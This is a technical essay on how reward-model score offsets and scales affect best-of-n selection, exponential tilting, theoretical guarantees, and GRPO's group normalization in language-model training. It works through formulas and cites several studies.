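The expected improvement is the integral, over v from u to 1, of 1 − v^N, the chance that at least one of N new responses ranks above v. With u = 0.9 and N = 16, it is 0.051 on every prompt where scores don't tie. Like a z-score, this number doesn't depend on how much the responses really differ.

### The gain in score

For Gaussian scores, best-of-n raises the expected score by

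gain(x) = s(x) · m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_n | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 3.24 |

The offset doesn't appear in the formula, and the average gain over many prompts is m_n times the average scale. Using the pooled standard deviation instead causes the error in the earlier example of two prompts with means of −3 and +3, where it predicts a gain of 5.6 and the real gain is 1.8. If all prompts have the same scale, the prediction is too high by a factor of

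1/√(1 − share),

where the share is the between-prompt variance share. The six main reward models in *Poolwise* had shares of 0.34 to 0.64 on HelpSteer2, which would inflate predicted gains by 23% to 67%.

Centering the scores before pooling removes most of this error. The rest remains because the standard deviation of the centered pool measures the root mean square of the scales rather than their average. If half the prompts have a scale of 0.5 and half have a scale of 2, the average is 1.25 but the root mean square is 1.46, so the prediction is still 17% too high.

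The pooled histogram can also give the curve the wrong shape. In the two-prompt example, drawing n scores from the two-humped pool and keeping the highest gives a gain 3.2 times the real one at n = 2 and 1.9 times the real one at n = 1,000. At small n, most of the apparent gain comes from replacing responses to the low-scoring prompt with responses to the other prompt. That part of the gain soon stops growing as n increases, so the pooled curve flattens earlier than the real one.

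There is no need to assume that scores are Gaussian if one has m scored responses to a prompt and wants a prediction for some n no larger than m. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the i-th one r_i. The average best score over all subsets of size n is

Σ r_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score r_i is the best in a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected best-of-n score.

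For a sample of five scores, −5, −4, −3.5, −3 and 0.5, the estimated best-of-4 score is −0.2, a gain of 2.8 over the mean. The Gaussian formula with the sample's standard deviation of 2.09 gives a gain of only 2.15, because it doesn't account for the right skew. When the scores are skewed left, the formula overestimates the gain. The creative-writing prompt that Aouad and colleagues measured has a skewness of −0.75 and an excess kurtosis of 1.19. A standard correction for these, the Cornish-Fisher expansion, lowers the predicted gain at n = 16 from 1.77 to about 1.47 standard deviations.

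After z-scoring, the gain on a Gaussian prompt is m_n for every reward model. Assigning random Gaussian numbers to responses would produce the same curve as an excellent reward model. Calibrated rewards carry even less information, since the expected rank of the selected response is n/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that this expected rank equals the win rate against the reference policy when the same reward model judges the comparison. Best-of-16 therefore has a win rate of 16/17, or about 94%, when judged by the reward model that made the selection, however good that model is.

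### Matching n to a tilting strength

In contrast to best-of-n, exponential tilting depends on the scale. Tilting multiplies the Gaussian density exp(−(r − mu)²/(2s²)) by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by s²/β. Setting this gain equal to that of best-of-n, s·m_n, gives

β = s(x) / m_n.

Faria and Smith derived a relation of this kind by matching the peaks of the two distributions instead of their means. For large n, the maximum of n Gaussian scores roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, whose peak lies above the prompt's mean by about

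s · [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))].

At n = 16 this is 1.60·s, so the matching β is 0.62·s. At n = 1,000 it is 0.32·s.

A single β therefore corresponds to very different values of n on different prompts. With β = 1, tilting raises the mean score by two standard deviations on a prompt with scale 2, about as much as best-of-27, but by only half a standard deviation on a prompt with scale 0.5, less than best-of-2. Tilting the z-scores with β = 1/m_n gives the same average gain as best-of-n on every Gaussian prompt.

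Only the centers of the two distributions match. Tilted scores keep the standard deviation s, while the standard deviation of best-of-n scores falls to 0.54·s at n = 16 and 0.35·s at n = 1,000. Tilting also needs less KL divergence for the same average gain, for example 1.56 nats instead of 1.84 at n = 16.

Faria and Smith's full derivation assumes that each prompt's scores are a mixture of two Gaussians, like the two-humped histograms they saw on math problems. They keep only the component with the larger variance and replace n with the number of samples expected from it. This approximation is correct for extremely large n, but it can fail badly at practical values of n.

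In the earlier example, half the responses are right, with a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are wrong, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. At n = 16, the formula puts the peak near 2.5, but the winning score averages 5.4. At n = 1,024, it gives 5.8, but the best of the right answers alone averages about 7.0. The formula's values are too low because it describes the wider component, while most winners still come from the narrower one.

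Their algorithm, QAlign, samples from the tilted distribution without retraining the language model. At each step it keeps the current response up to a random position, has the language model rewrite the rest, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · (old length)/(new length)}.

The offset cancels from the difference, but the scale doesn't. Faria and Smith chose β = 0.5 for a general reward model because about half of the rewrites were accepted at that value on 128 grade-school math problems, and then used it on all five benchmarks. The effective strength of optimization on the other benchmarks therefore depended on their score scales.

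With 1,024 samples per question, QAlign averaged 67.1% accuracy and best-of-n averaged 53.5%. But QAlign chooses its answer by a vote among its samples, or by an equivalent method for open-ended answers, and voting among ordinary samples reached 62.3%. Much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-n may therefore come from voting.

### Averaging prompts at equal KL

For a given n, best-of-n has nearly the same KL divergence on every prompt, except those with only a few likely answers. This makes averaging easy. Suppose the gain in true reward on each prompt follows the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted, with d the square root of the KL divergence:

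R_x = d · (a_x − b_x · d).

Since d is the same for all prompts, the average gain is also a parabola, whose coefficients are the averages of a_x and b_x. But a parabola can fit the average well even when individual prompts follow other curves.

The best n can also differ widely between prompts, which the averaged curve doesn't show. Suppose a is 1 for two prompts, while b is 0.25 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their true rewards peak at d = 2 and d = 1, or about 150 and 6 samples. The averaged curve peaks at d = 1.33, or about 15 samples, where the average gain is 0.67. Choosing n separately for each prompt would raise the average gain to 0.75.

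Under tilting with the same β for every prompt, d is proportional to s(x) for Gaussian scores. The average gain plotted against the square root of the average KL is still a parabola, but its coefficients weight a_x by s(x) and b_x by s(x)². If half the prompts have scale 0.5, half have scale 2, and all have the same a, the fitted a is 14% lower than for best-of-n. Fitted coefficients can therefore differ between optimization methods just because scales vary, even if the gain on each prompt depends on KL in the same way under both methods.

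### From score to true reward

Let ρ(x) be the correlation between score and true reward among responses to prompt x, and let t(x) be the standard deviation of the true reward. If the two are jointly Gaussian, each extra point of score predicts ρ·t/s extra points of true reward. Best-of-n adds s·m_n points of score, so

true gain(x) = ρ(x) · t(x) · m_n.

The reward model's scale cancels, as it must, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the selection. Perfect selection would gain t(x)·m_n, so best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ(x) of the possible gain. Landesberg calls this fraction recovery and defines it, without assuming a distribution, as

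(average quality of selected − average of random) / (average of best available − average of random).

The correlation in the formula must be the one within prompts. Researchers more often report the correlation over all prompts and responses together, which is

r = ρ_B · √(B_S · B_T) + ρ_W · √((1 − B_S)(1 − B_T)).

Here B_S and B_T are the shares of the variance in the scores and the labels that come from differences between prompts, ρ_B is the correlation between prompt means, and ρ_W is the correlation between deviations from those means. Only the term with ρ_W concerns selection.

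Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four candidate responses, three from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the reference labels were quality scores that came with the dataset. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall and 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

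Given the shares of 74% for the judge and 81% for the labels, agreement on prompt means contributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had ranked responses within prompts at random, and would have risen only to 0.63 if its within-prompt deviations had matched those of the labels perfectly. Landesberg also proves that the overall correlation does not determine the recovery at any value between 0 and 1.

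The within-prompt correlation predicts recovery much better. Landesberg repeated the study with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

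The Gaussian formula, which sets recovery equal to the within-prompt correlation, is off by less than six percentage points for every judge. Using the overall correlation instead overestimates recovery by 11 to 23 points. On 512 math problems with 32 responses each, where responses were labeled right or wrong, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The overall correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.38, because just 30% of the label variance was between prompts.

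In the main study, recovery was six points below the within-prompt correlation, a gap Landesberg attributes mainly to ties. GPT-5, the judge, used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the untied pairs must come mostly from responses that scored below a tied group at the top. The judge ruled out weaker responses, and the choice among those tied at the top was random.

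When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs whose labels differed but which had tied under separate scoring, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often distinguish responses it had scored equally. Landesberg also rounded the original scores to 20 levels, saw no change, and concluded that coarse scores aren't the whole problem. But the judge had used only about 20 values to begin with, so this rounding could hardly have made a difference.

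Direct comparison didn't help in a smaller test where the judge compared every pair among four candidates. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 12.3% from pairwise comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5, it was 68.6% from pairwise comparisons and 79.8% from separate scores. The GPT-5 test had only 40 prompts, and its 79.8% is far from the main study's 21.0%, so recovery depends heavily on the sample and its labels.

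These results all come from language model judges. Reward model scores hardly ever tie, so the Gaussian formula might fit reward models better, but these experiments don't show how large ρ(x) is for them. Most of the candidates also came from different models or system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually samples from one policy. Landesberg's only single-policy test gave a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2%, but its 24 prompts are too few to reject the formula.

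Differences in scale can also distort the within-prompt correlation when it is calculated by pooling deviations from many prompts. Suppose the true reward has the same spread on two prompts. Scores on the first have a scale of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with true reward, while scores on the second have a scale of 4 and no correlation. Recovery under the Gaussian model is 40%, but the pooled within-prompt correlation is 0.14 because the larger scale gives the uncorrelated scores more weight. Dividing each prompt's score deviations by its scale before pooling raises the correlation to 0.40, which matches the recovery. Standardization therefore improves the prediction of true gains here, even though it makes the proxy curve uninformative.

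### When wrong answers have wider scores

The Gaussian formula assumes that true reward rises linearly with the score, even at very high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for math and coding problems. It used trained reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher mean scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often had larger variance. The main exception was the reward model Sky-Qwen-4B.

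The mixture of right and wrong answers above has this pattern. Best-of-n raises accuracy from 50% to about 96% at n = 16, but it then falls to about 88% at n = 1,024 and eventually to zero, as the highest-scoring answer comes increasingly from the wider component. The within-prompt correlation is 0.78 throughout. With that value, the Gaussian formula predicts an accuracy of 119% at n = 16 and no fall at any n.

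Predicting this decline requires separate score distributions for right and wrong answers on each prompt, because the offset and scale of all the prompt's scores together can't reveal it.

### Guarantees based on squared error

Theorists have also tried to bound the loss from an imperfect reward model without assuming a distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with any better policy π* on a single prompt. They measure the reward model's error as

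ε² = average of (score − true reward)²

over the reference policy's responses. They prove that the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

Scores and true rewards must lie between 0 and R_max, and n must be large enough relative to C, the average of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π*. C is large if π* favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The left term shrinks as n grows because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The right term grows because, with more samples, errors in the scores are also more likely to determine which response is selected.

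An arbitrary offset can make this bound uninformative. If the errors average zero and ε² is 0.01, adding 5 to every score raises ε² to 25.01. At n = 16, the right-hand term rises from 0.4 to 20, even though best-of-n still picks the same responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure.

The bound can be repaired for best-of-n. Since a·r + c leads to the same selection for any positive a and any c, one can use whichever values make ε² smallest, provided the adjusted scores stay within the allowed range. That is a linear regression of true reward on score within the prompt, and for a positive correlation its remaining error is

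ε² = t(x)² · (1 − ρ(x)²).

The guarantee then depends on the same within-prompt correlation as the Gaussian formula, but it is far more pessimistic. At ρ = 0.27, the right-hand term for n = 4 is 1.9·t(x), while even perfect selection from four Gaussian responses gains 1.03·t(x). The comparison is rough because the theorem does not specify its constant.

With the best choice of n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, and that another algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the optimal rate of ε. It samples from

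π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max{0, (r(x,y) − λ(x))/β},

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding an offset to the scores raises λ(x) by the same amount, so the policy doesn't change. (The code also uses R_max to decide how many samples to reject, so a user who shifts the scores must shift that limit too.) The scale does matter, since doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. One β for all prompts therefore optimizes harder on prompts with larger scales, as it does under tilting.

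### Guarantees based on pairwise error

Sriraman and Block object that multiplying the scores by a constant changes the squared error but not which response is selected. They replace the squared error with the pairwise error ε_pw, the probability that the score and the true reward disagree about which of two random reference responses is better. A tie in only one of the two measures counts as half a disagreement. They also measure performance by the true win rate against the reference policy instead of the average true reward. Both quantities depend only on ranks, so a strictly increasing transformation of a prompt's scores does not change them.

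The win rate of best-of-n then falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw),

where E_M is the total probability by which π* exceeds M times the reference policy. The factor n appears because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so it can't make disagreements more than n times as frequent. Sriraman and Block also prove that no algorithm that only samples from the reference policy and scores the results can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is thus close to optimal for win rate.

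This table lists what changes when someone adjusts each prompt's scores in a different way.

| Quantity | Add c(x) | Multiply by a(x) > 0 | Apply any increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response that best-of-n selects | same | same | same |
| Pairwise error | same | same | same |
| Correlation within one prompt | same | same | changes |
| Within-prompt correlation from pooled deviations | same | changes | changes |
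| Policy from tilting or InferenceTimePessimism | same | changes | changes |
| Overall correlation | changes | changes | changes |
| Squared error | changes | changes | changes |

The pairwise guarantee isn't useful for forecasting, even though it holds under every transformation. The larger networks that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained agreed with human raters on the order of about 76% of pairs. If all the disagreement is the network's error, n·ε_pw exceeds 1 at n = 5, which makes the guarantee uninformative because a win rate can't be higher than 1. In the Gaussian model, the pairwise error is arccos(ρ)/π, so an error of 24% corresponds to a correlation of 0.73, and best-of-n would achieve 73% of the possible gain at every n. The guarantee is much weaker than this estimate because it allows all the errors to be among the highest-scoring responses.

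Ranks also don't show how bad a mistake is. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which a reward model gives the same top score to a group of responses, most of them extremely valuable and a few worthless. The pairwise error can be arbitrarily small, but an algorithm can't tell the worthless responses from the valuable ones, and the expected loss grows without limit as the valuable ones become more valuable.

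A small squared error doesn't ensure a small pairwise error either. In another of their examples, half the responses have the maximum true reward and the rest are nearly tied. Tiny random errors scramble the order of the nearly tied responses, so the pairwise error stays above 6% however small the squared error becomes. This reordering hardly affects the average true reward, but it does affect a measure that counts every comparison equally.

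Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M, for a fixed M. The error term in its guarantee is M·ε_pw, which doesn't depend on N. With M = 8 and many samples, its win rate as judged by the reward model is 93.8%, almost the same as for best-of-16. But it can never make a response much more than eight times as likely as under the reference policy.

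## What group normalization does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of a prompt's scores as well as their order, while best-of-n uses only the order. One standard algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), rescales the scores automatically. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it for math problems in 2024 and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

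For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses from the current policy, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / S,

where r̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one round, and a KL penalty with weight β holds the policy near the reference policy.

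### Subtracting the group mean

Any constant c(x) in a prompt's scores is in both r_i and the group mean r̄, so it cancels in r_i − r̄. Subtracting the mean also leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. r_i − r̄ is (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the average of the other G − 1 scores, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor. The other scores don't depend on response i, so subtracting their average adds only noise with mean zero to the update. When offsets are large, subtracting the mean removes far more noise than it adds.

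This argument fails if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Developers who want varied output sometimes add a bonus for differing from the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective, because a response that makes the others more distinctive also raises the mean subtracted from its own reward. In a group of G responses, a bonus based on pairwise differences keeps only (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its proper weight, which is zero for groups of two and 3/7 for groups of eight.

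Dividing by the standard deviation changed the result again. In a test with four possible answers and groups of four, the predicted final probability of the best answer was 0.88 with centering alone and 0.69 with division. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with division ended at 0.70. With groups of six, division made almost no difference.

This problem would arise if the rewards were ranks within the group, because the average rank is the same for every group. Training could not raise the average reward, yet GRPO would still push the policy toward responses that outrank the others. Reward model scores don't cause the problem, because the model scores each response separately.

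### Dividing by the group standard deviation

In a large group, S is close to the standard deviation of scores under the current policy, s_π. For one prompt, GRPO then pushes the policy in the direction that increases

(average of r under π) / s_π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with s_π held at its current value during each step. As with z-scores, this is equivalent to using raw scores with a penalty weight of β·s_π. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call this product the effective regularization constant. For finite groups, *SocialRL* (2026) derives that the remaining error in the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

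Training stops changing the policy when

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / (β·s_π)).

This is exponential tilting, except that s_π depends on the tilted policy itself. Tilting leaves the standard deviation s of Gaussian scores unchanged, so s_π = s. Replacing β with β·s changes the gain from s²/β to s/β, and the KL divergence from s²/(2β²) to 1/(2β²). For two Gaussian prompts at β = 1, this gives:

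| Scores used in training | Gain, s = 0.5 | Gain, s = 2 | KL, s = 0.5 | KL, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw or centered | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Divided by the group s.d. | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gains are in the reward model's original units. Division doubles the gain on the narrow prompt and halves it on the wide one. It also raises the narrow prompt's share of the total KL from 6% to 50%.

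### When tilting changes the spread

For Gaussian scores, GRPO gives the same result as tilting on z-scores computed once from the reference policy. Other score distributions get narrower or wider as the policy changes, and GRPO keeps dividing by the new standard deviation.

Suppose a prompt's scores form two equal humps centered at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is 2.24. Tilting on fixed z-scores with β = 1 puts 86% of responses in the upper hump, raises the mean score by 1.87 and gives a KL divergence of 0.38 nats. It also reduces the standard deviation to 1.72. GRPO divides by this smaller number, which strengthens the push toward the upper hump and narrows the distribution further. The distribution settles with 96% of responses in the upper hump, a mean score gain of 2.61 and a KL divergence of 0.82 nats, more than twice the value predicted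 from fixed z-scores.

If there are only two possible answers, the scores don't vary within each hump, so the standard deviation can fall to zero. Fixed z-scores with β = 1 would raise the better answer's probability from 50% to 88%. Under GRPO with the same penalty, it rises to 100%. Vojnovic and Yun show that this happens whenever β is below a threshold, which is about 1.51 for a 50/50 reference policy.

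Above the threshold, Vojnovic and Yun's equation has two solutions, which are 76% and 98.6% at β = 2. The sign of the derivative shows that only the lower one maximizes the objective, although Vojnovic and Yun describe both as doing so. A policy slightly above 98.6% would move up to 100%, and one slightly below would fall back to 76%.

### The direction of the KL penalty

These calculations assume that the penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), as in the usual objective. GRPO's original formula averages

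π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

over the sampled responses. This is a correct estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀) when the responses come from π. However, training follows the gradient of the penalty, and Vojnovic and Yun show that this gradient is the one for KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. For large groups, the policy then stops changing when

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) / (1 − z(x,y)/β),

where z is the response's standardized score under π. The denominator must be positive, so no response that the policy still produces can score more than β standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian has no highest score, so for exactly Gaussian scores the equation has no solution.

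With two possible answers, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rarely the reference policy gave it. This bound is 99.8% at β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library. In real training, the policy may never reach this probability, because training can reinforce an answer only after the policy samples it. Multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the sampling policy's restores KL(π ‖ π₀) as the penalty. The Gaussian example applies to this corrected version.

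### Averaging when prompts move by different amounts

Best-of-n gives nearly every prompt the same KL, so averaging parabolas yields another parabola. Reinforcement learning can move some prompts much further than others. The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning is R = d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Let D be the square root of the average KL over all prompts. If a prompt's d is always k times D, its gain is

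k · D · (a − b·log k − b·log D),

which is the same form with different constants. The average over prompts then keeps the form too. This covers Gaussian prompts under tilting, where k is proportional to s(x) for raw scores and equals 1 after standardization, so standardizing changes only the fitted a and b.

The averaged curve changes form when the ratios between prompts change during training. Suppose the gain in true reward is d(1 − 0.25·d) on both an essay prompt and a yes-or-no prompt, but the yes-or-no prompt can't move by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once it reaches that limit, only the essay prompt moves, with d = √(2D² − 0.69). The average gain contains this square root, so it is no longer a parabola in D. The essay prompt's true reward peaks at 4 nats, while the averaged curve peaks at 2.35 nats. Someone who took the averaged curve to describe a typical prompt would expect overoptimization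 on essays to begin much too early.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Most research on the division concerns rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for this case. If k of G answers are right, the group's standard deviation is

S = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Each right answer has an advantage of (G − k)/(G·S) and each wrong one has −k/(G·S). Let v₊ and v₋ be the average gradients of log-probability for the right and wrong answers. Averaging advantage times gradient over the group gives

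update = S · (v₊ − v₋).

This is called the group-standard-deviation identity. The update is proportional to S² before dividing by the group's standard deviation S, so it is still proportional to S afterward. In a group of eight answers, S is 0.33 when one is right and 0.5 when four are right. If the gradient difference v₊ − v₋ has the same length in both cases, the update with one right answer is 66% as large as the update with four when we divide by S, and 44% as large when we don't.

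For large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective from the pass rate p to 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Improving a prompt's pass rate by one percentage point therefore counts for 2 points at a pass rate of 50% and for 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the division to avoid this bias toward very hard and very easy prompts. It also drops normalization by response length.

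Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. For very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update size without division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, because small groups of answers to such problems are often all right or all wrong and then give no update. This happens for 44% of groups of eight.

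The simulation also supports the division. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. But each of the 6,000 prompts had its own adjustable parameter, so learning one problem couldn't help or hurt performance on another, as it can in a language model.

### What carries over to continuous scores

The identity itself doesn't hold for reward model scores. For any kind of reward, each component of the GRPO update equals

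(correlation of score and gradient in the group) × (standard deviation of the gradient in the group).

This formula does not depend on the scale of the scores. With right-or-wrong rewards, a nearly unanimous group still gives a small update, because S shrinks as more answers agree. But with continuous scores, a group whose best and worst responses are a hundredth of a point apart can give as large an update as one whose responses are ten points apart. Reward model scores rarely tie exactly, so almost every group produces an update.

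Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a constant has no effect on GRPO with either kind of reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers therefore can't give some prompts more weight by multiplying their right-or-wrong rewards before standardizing, because the division removes the weights. Applying a nonlinear function to continuous scores does have an effect, because it changes the relative spacing between the responses' scores.

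Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, found another effect of small groups. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all the answers are wrong in 43% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the average pass rate is 17.6%, so the group mean is too high on average. For easy problems, it is too low. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy learns too little from hard problems.

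That conclusion needs qualifying because, as they say themselves, the group mean is unbiased over all groups, and unanimous groups contribute no update under centering anyway. The expected centered update on the prompt is therefore correct, apart from the constant factor (G − 1)/G. The bias would distort the balance between prompts if a developer resampled each prompt until its group was mixed. The prompt with a 10% pass rate would then get 1.76 times its ordinary weight.

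Yang and colleagues extend their result to continuous scores between 0 and 1, provided that training uses only groups in which at least two scores differ by more than a threshold. GRPO doesn't normally apply such a filter to reward model scores, but a developer might add one to avoid learning from trivial differences. If scores were left-skewed, like those Aouad and colleagues measured on single prompts, the filter would disproportionately keep groups with an unusually bad response, so the means of those groups would be too low.

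The choice of normalization made little difference in one set of training runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with four variants of GRPO. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO with one seed. Dr. GRPO's lead is about as large as the difference between its two seeds, and the runs were only 80 steps long.

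Hou also flipped 10% of the training rewards at random, and the two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from correct rewards. The explanation offered is that flips shift and shrink the expected reward, and that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels a shift and a change of scale. This is only partly right, because the normalization cancels a transformation applied equally to every score in the group, but random flips affect only some answers. At a pass rate of 20%, flips reduce the average reward difference between right and wrong answers by 20% and raise the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.44. After dividing by the standard deviation, the difference is 27% smaller than without flips. The division therefore weakens the signal a little further, so the good results must have another cause, such as averaging over many groups.

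### Equalized scales and magnified noise

The argument for dividing reward model scores by their group's standard deviation is that the scale of the scores partly reflects labeller noise and training details rather than quality. With raw scores, these factors help determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy, measured in KL divergence, on each prompt.

The case against dividing is that a small scale may mean the responses really are about equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each score as a true utility f plus noise with variance τ². The group's variance is then about Var(f) + τ², and only the fraction

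Var(f) / (Var(f) + τ²)

of the advantages' variance comes from true differences. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while the true utilities have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The fraction is 80% for the first prompt and 4% for the second, yet after division both prompts have advantages of the same size. With centering alone, the second prompt's advantages are still 46% as large as the first's, so dropping the division reduces its influence without eliminating it. Nor is a reward model's noise random from one scoring to the next. If the model overrates a certain style, every response in that style gets the same error, and larger groups don't average it out.

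The two Gaussian prompts, with scales of 0.5 and 2, show what the choice between raw and standardized scores depends on. For a fair comparison, both methods use the same average KL, 1.06 nats, which requires lowering β to 0.69 for the standardized scores. Tilting on raw scores raises the mean score by 0.5 standard deviations on the narrow prompt and 2 on the wide one, while tilting on standardized scores raises it by 1.46 on both. The table gives the average gain in true reward, assuming scores track true reward perfectly except where noted.

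| What the scales reflect | Raw scores | Divided by the group s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: true reward has s.d. 1 on both prompts | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Quality: true reward has s.d. 0.5 and 2 | 2.13 | 1.82 |
| True reward has s.d. 1 on both, but the narrow prompt's scores are pure noise | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| True reward has s.d. 1 on both, but the wide prompt's scores are pure noise | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Dividing helps if the scales are arbitrary or if wide scales come from errors. It hurts if wide scales mark prompts where the choice of response matters, or if narrow scales mark prompts where the reward model can't tell responses apart. A histogram of scores won't show which case applies, since the scores are the same in all four rows.

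Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the effect of extreme scores, since no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1). With centering alone, one erroneous score of a million would dominate the batch.

### Tests of dropping the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports the most direct test with a learned reward model. The paper compares GRPO with and without division by the group's standard deviation, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, from 61.1% to 68.1%. It also raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which measures variety, from 2.08 to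 2.28.

The paper repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favor diversity. Removing the division improved 14 of the 15 results across all three rewards and five measures. Removing it had little effect on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, which agrees with Hou's ablation.

The paper attributes the improvement to noise being magnified less. That is plausible, but dropping the division also shifts training toward prompts with large scales and changes the strength of the reward relative to any KL penalty. Either change could help even if the scores contained no noise. Separating the explanations would require estimating how well the scores track quality on prompts with small and large scales.

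When rewards are continuous, dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm even without noise. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, with the Brier score or the log score as the reward. Under either score, a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it believes. Standardization worsened both scores and made the forecasts too extreme, although the top-ranked outcome was right about as often as before.

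The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose all the forecasts in a group are near 90%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point increases the penalty nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as it reduces the penalty if the event does. This keeps forecasts at 90% for events with a 90% chance of happening, since they happen nine times as often as not. But all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their scores is also nine times as large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by it makes the two changes equal in size, so training pushes the forecast up for any event that is more likely than not.

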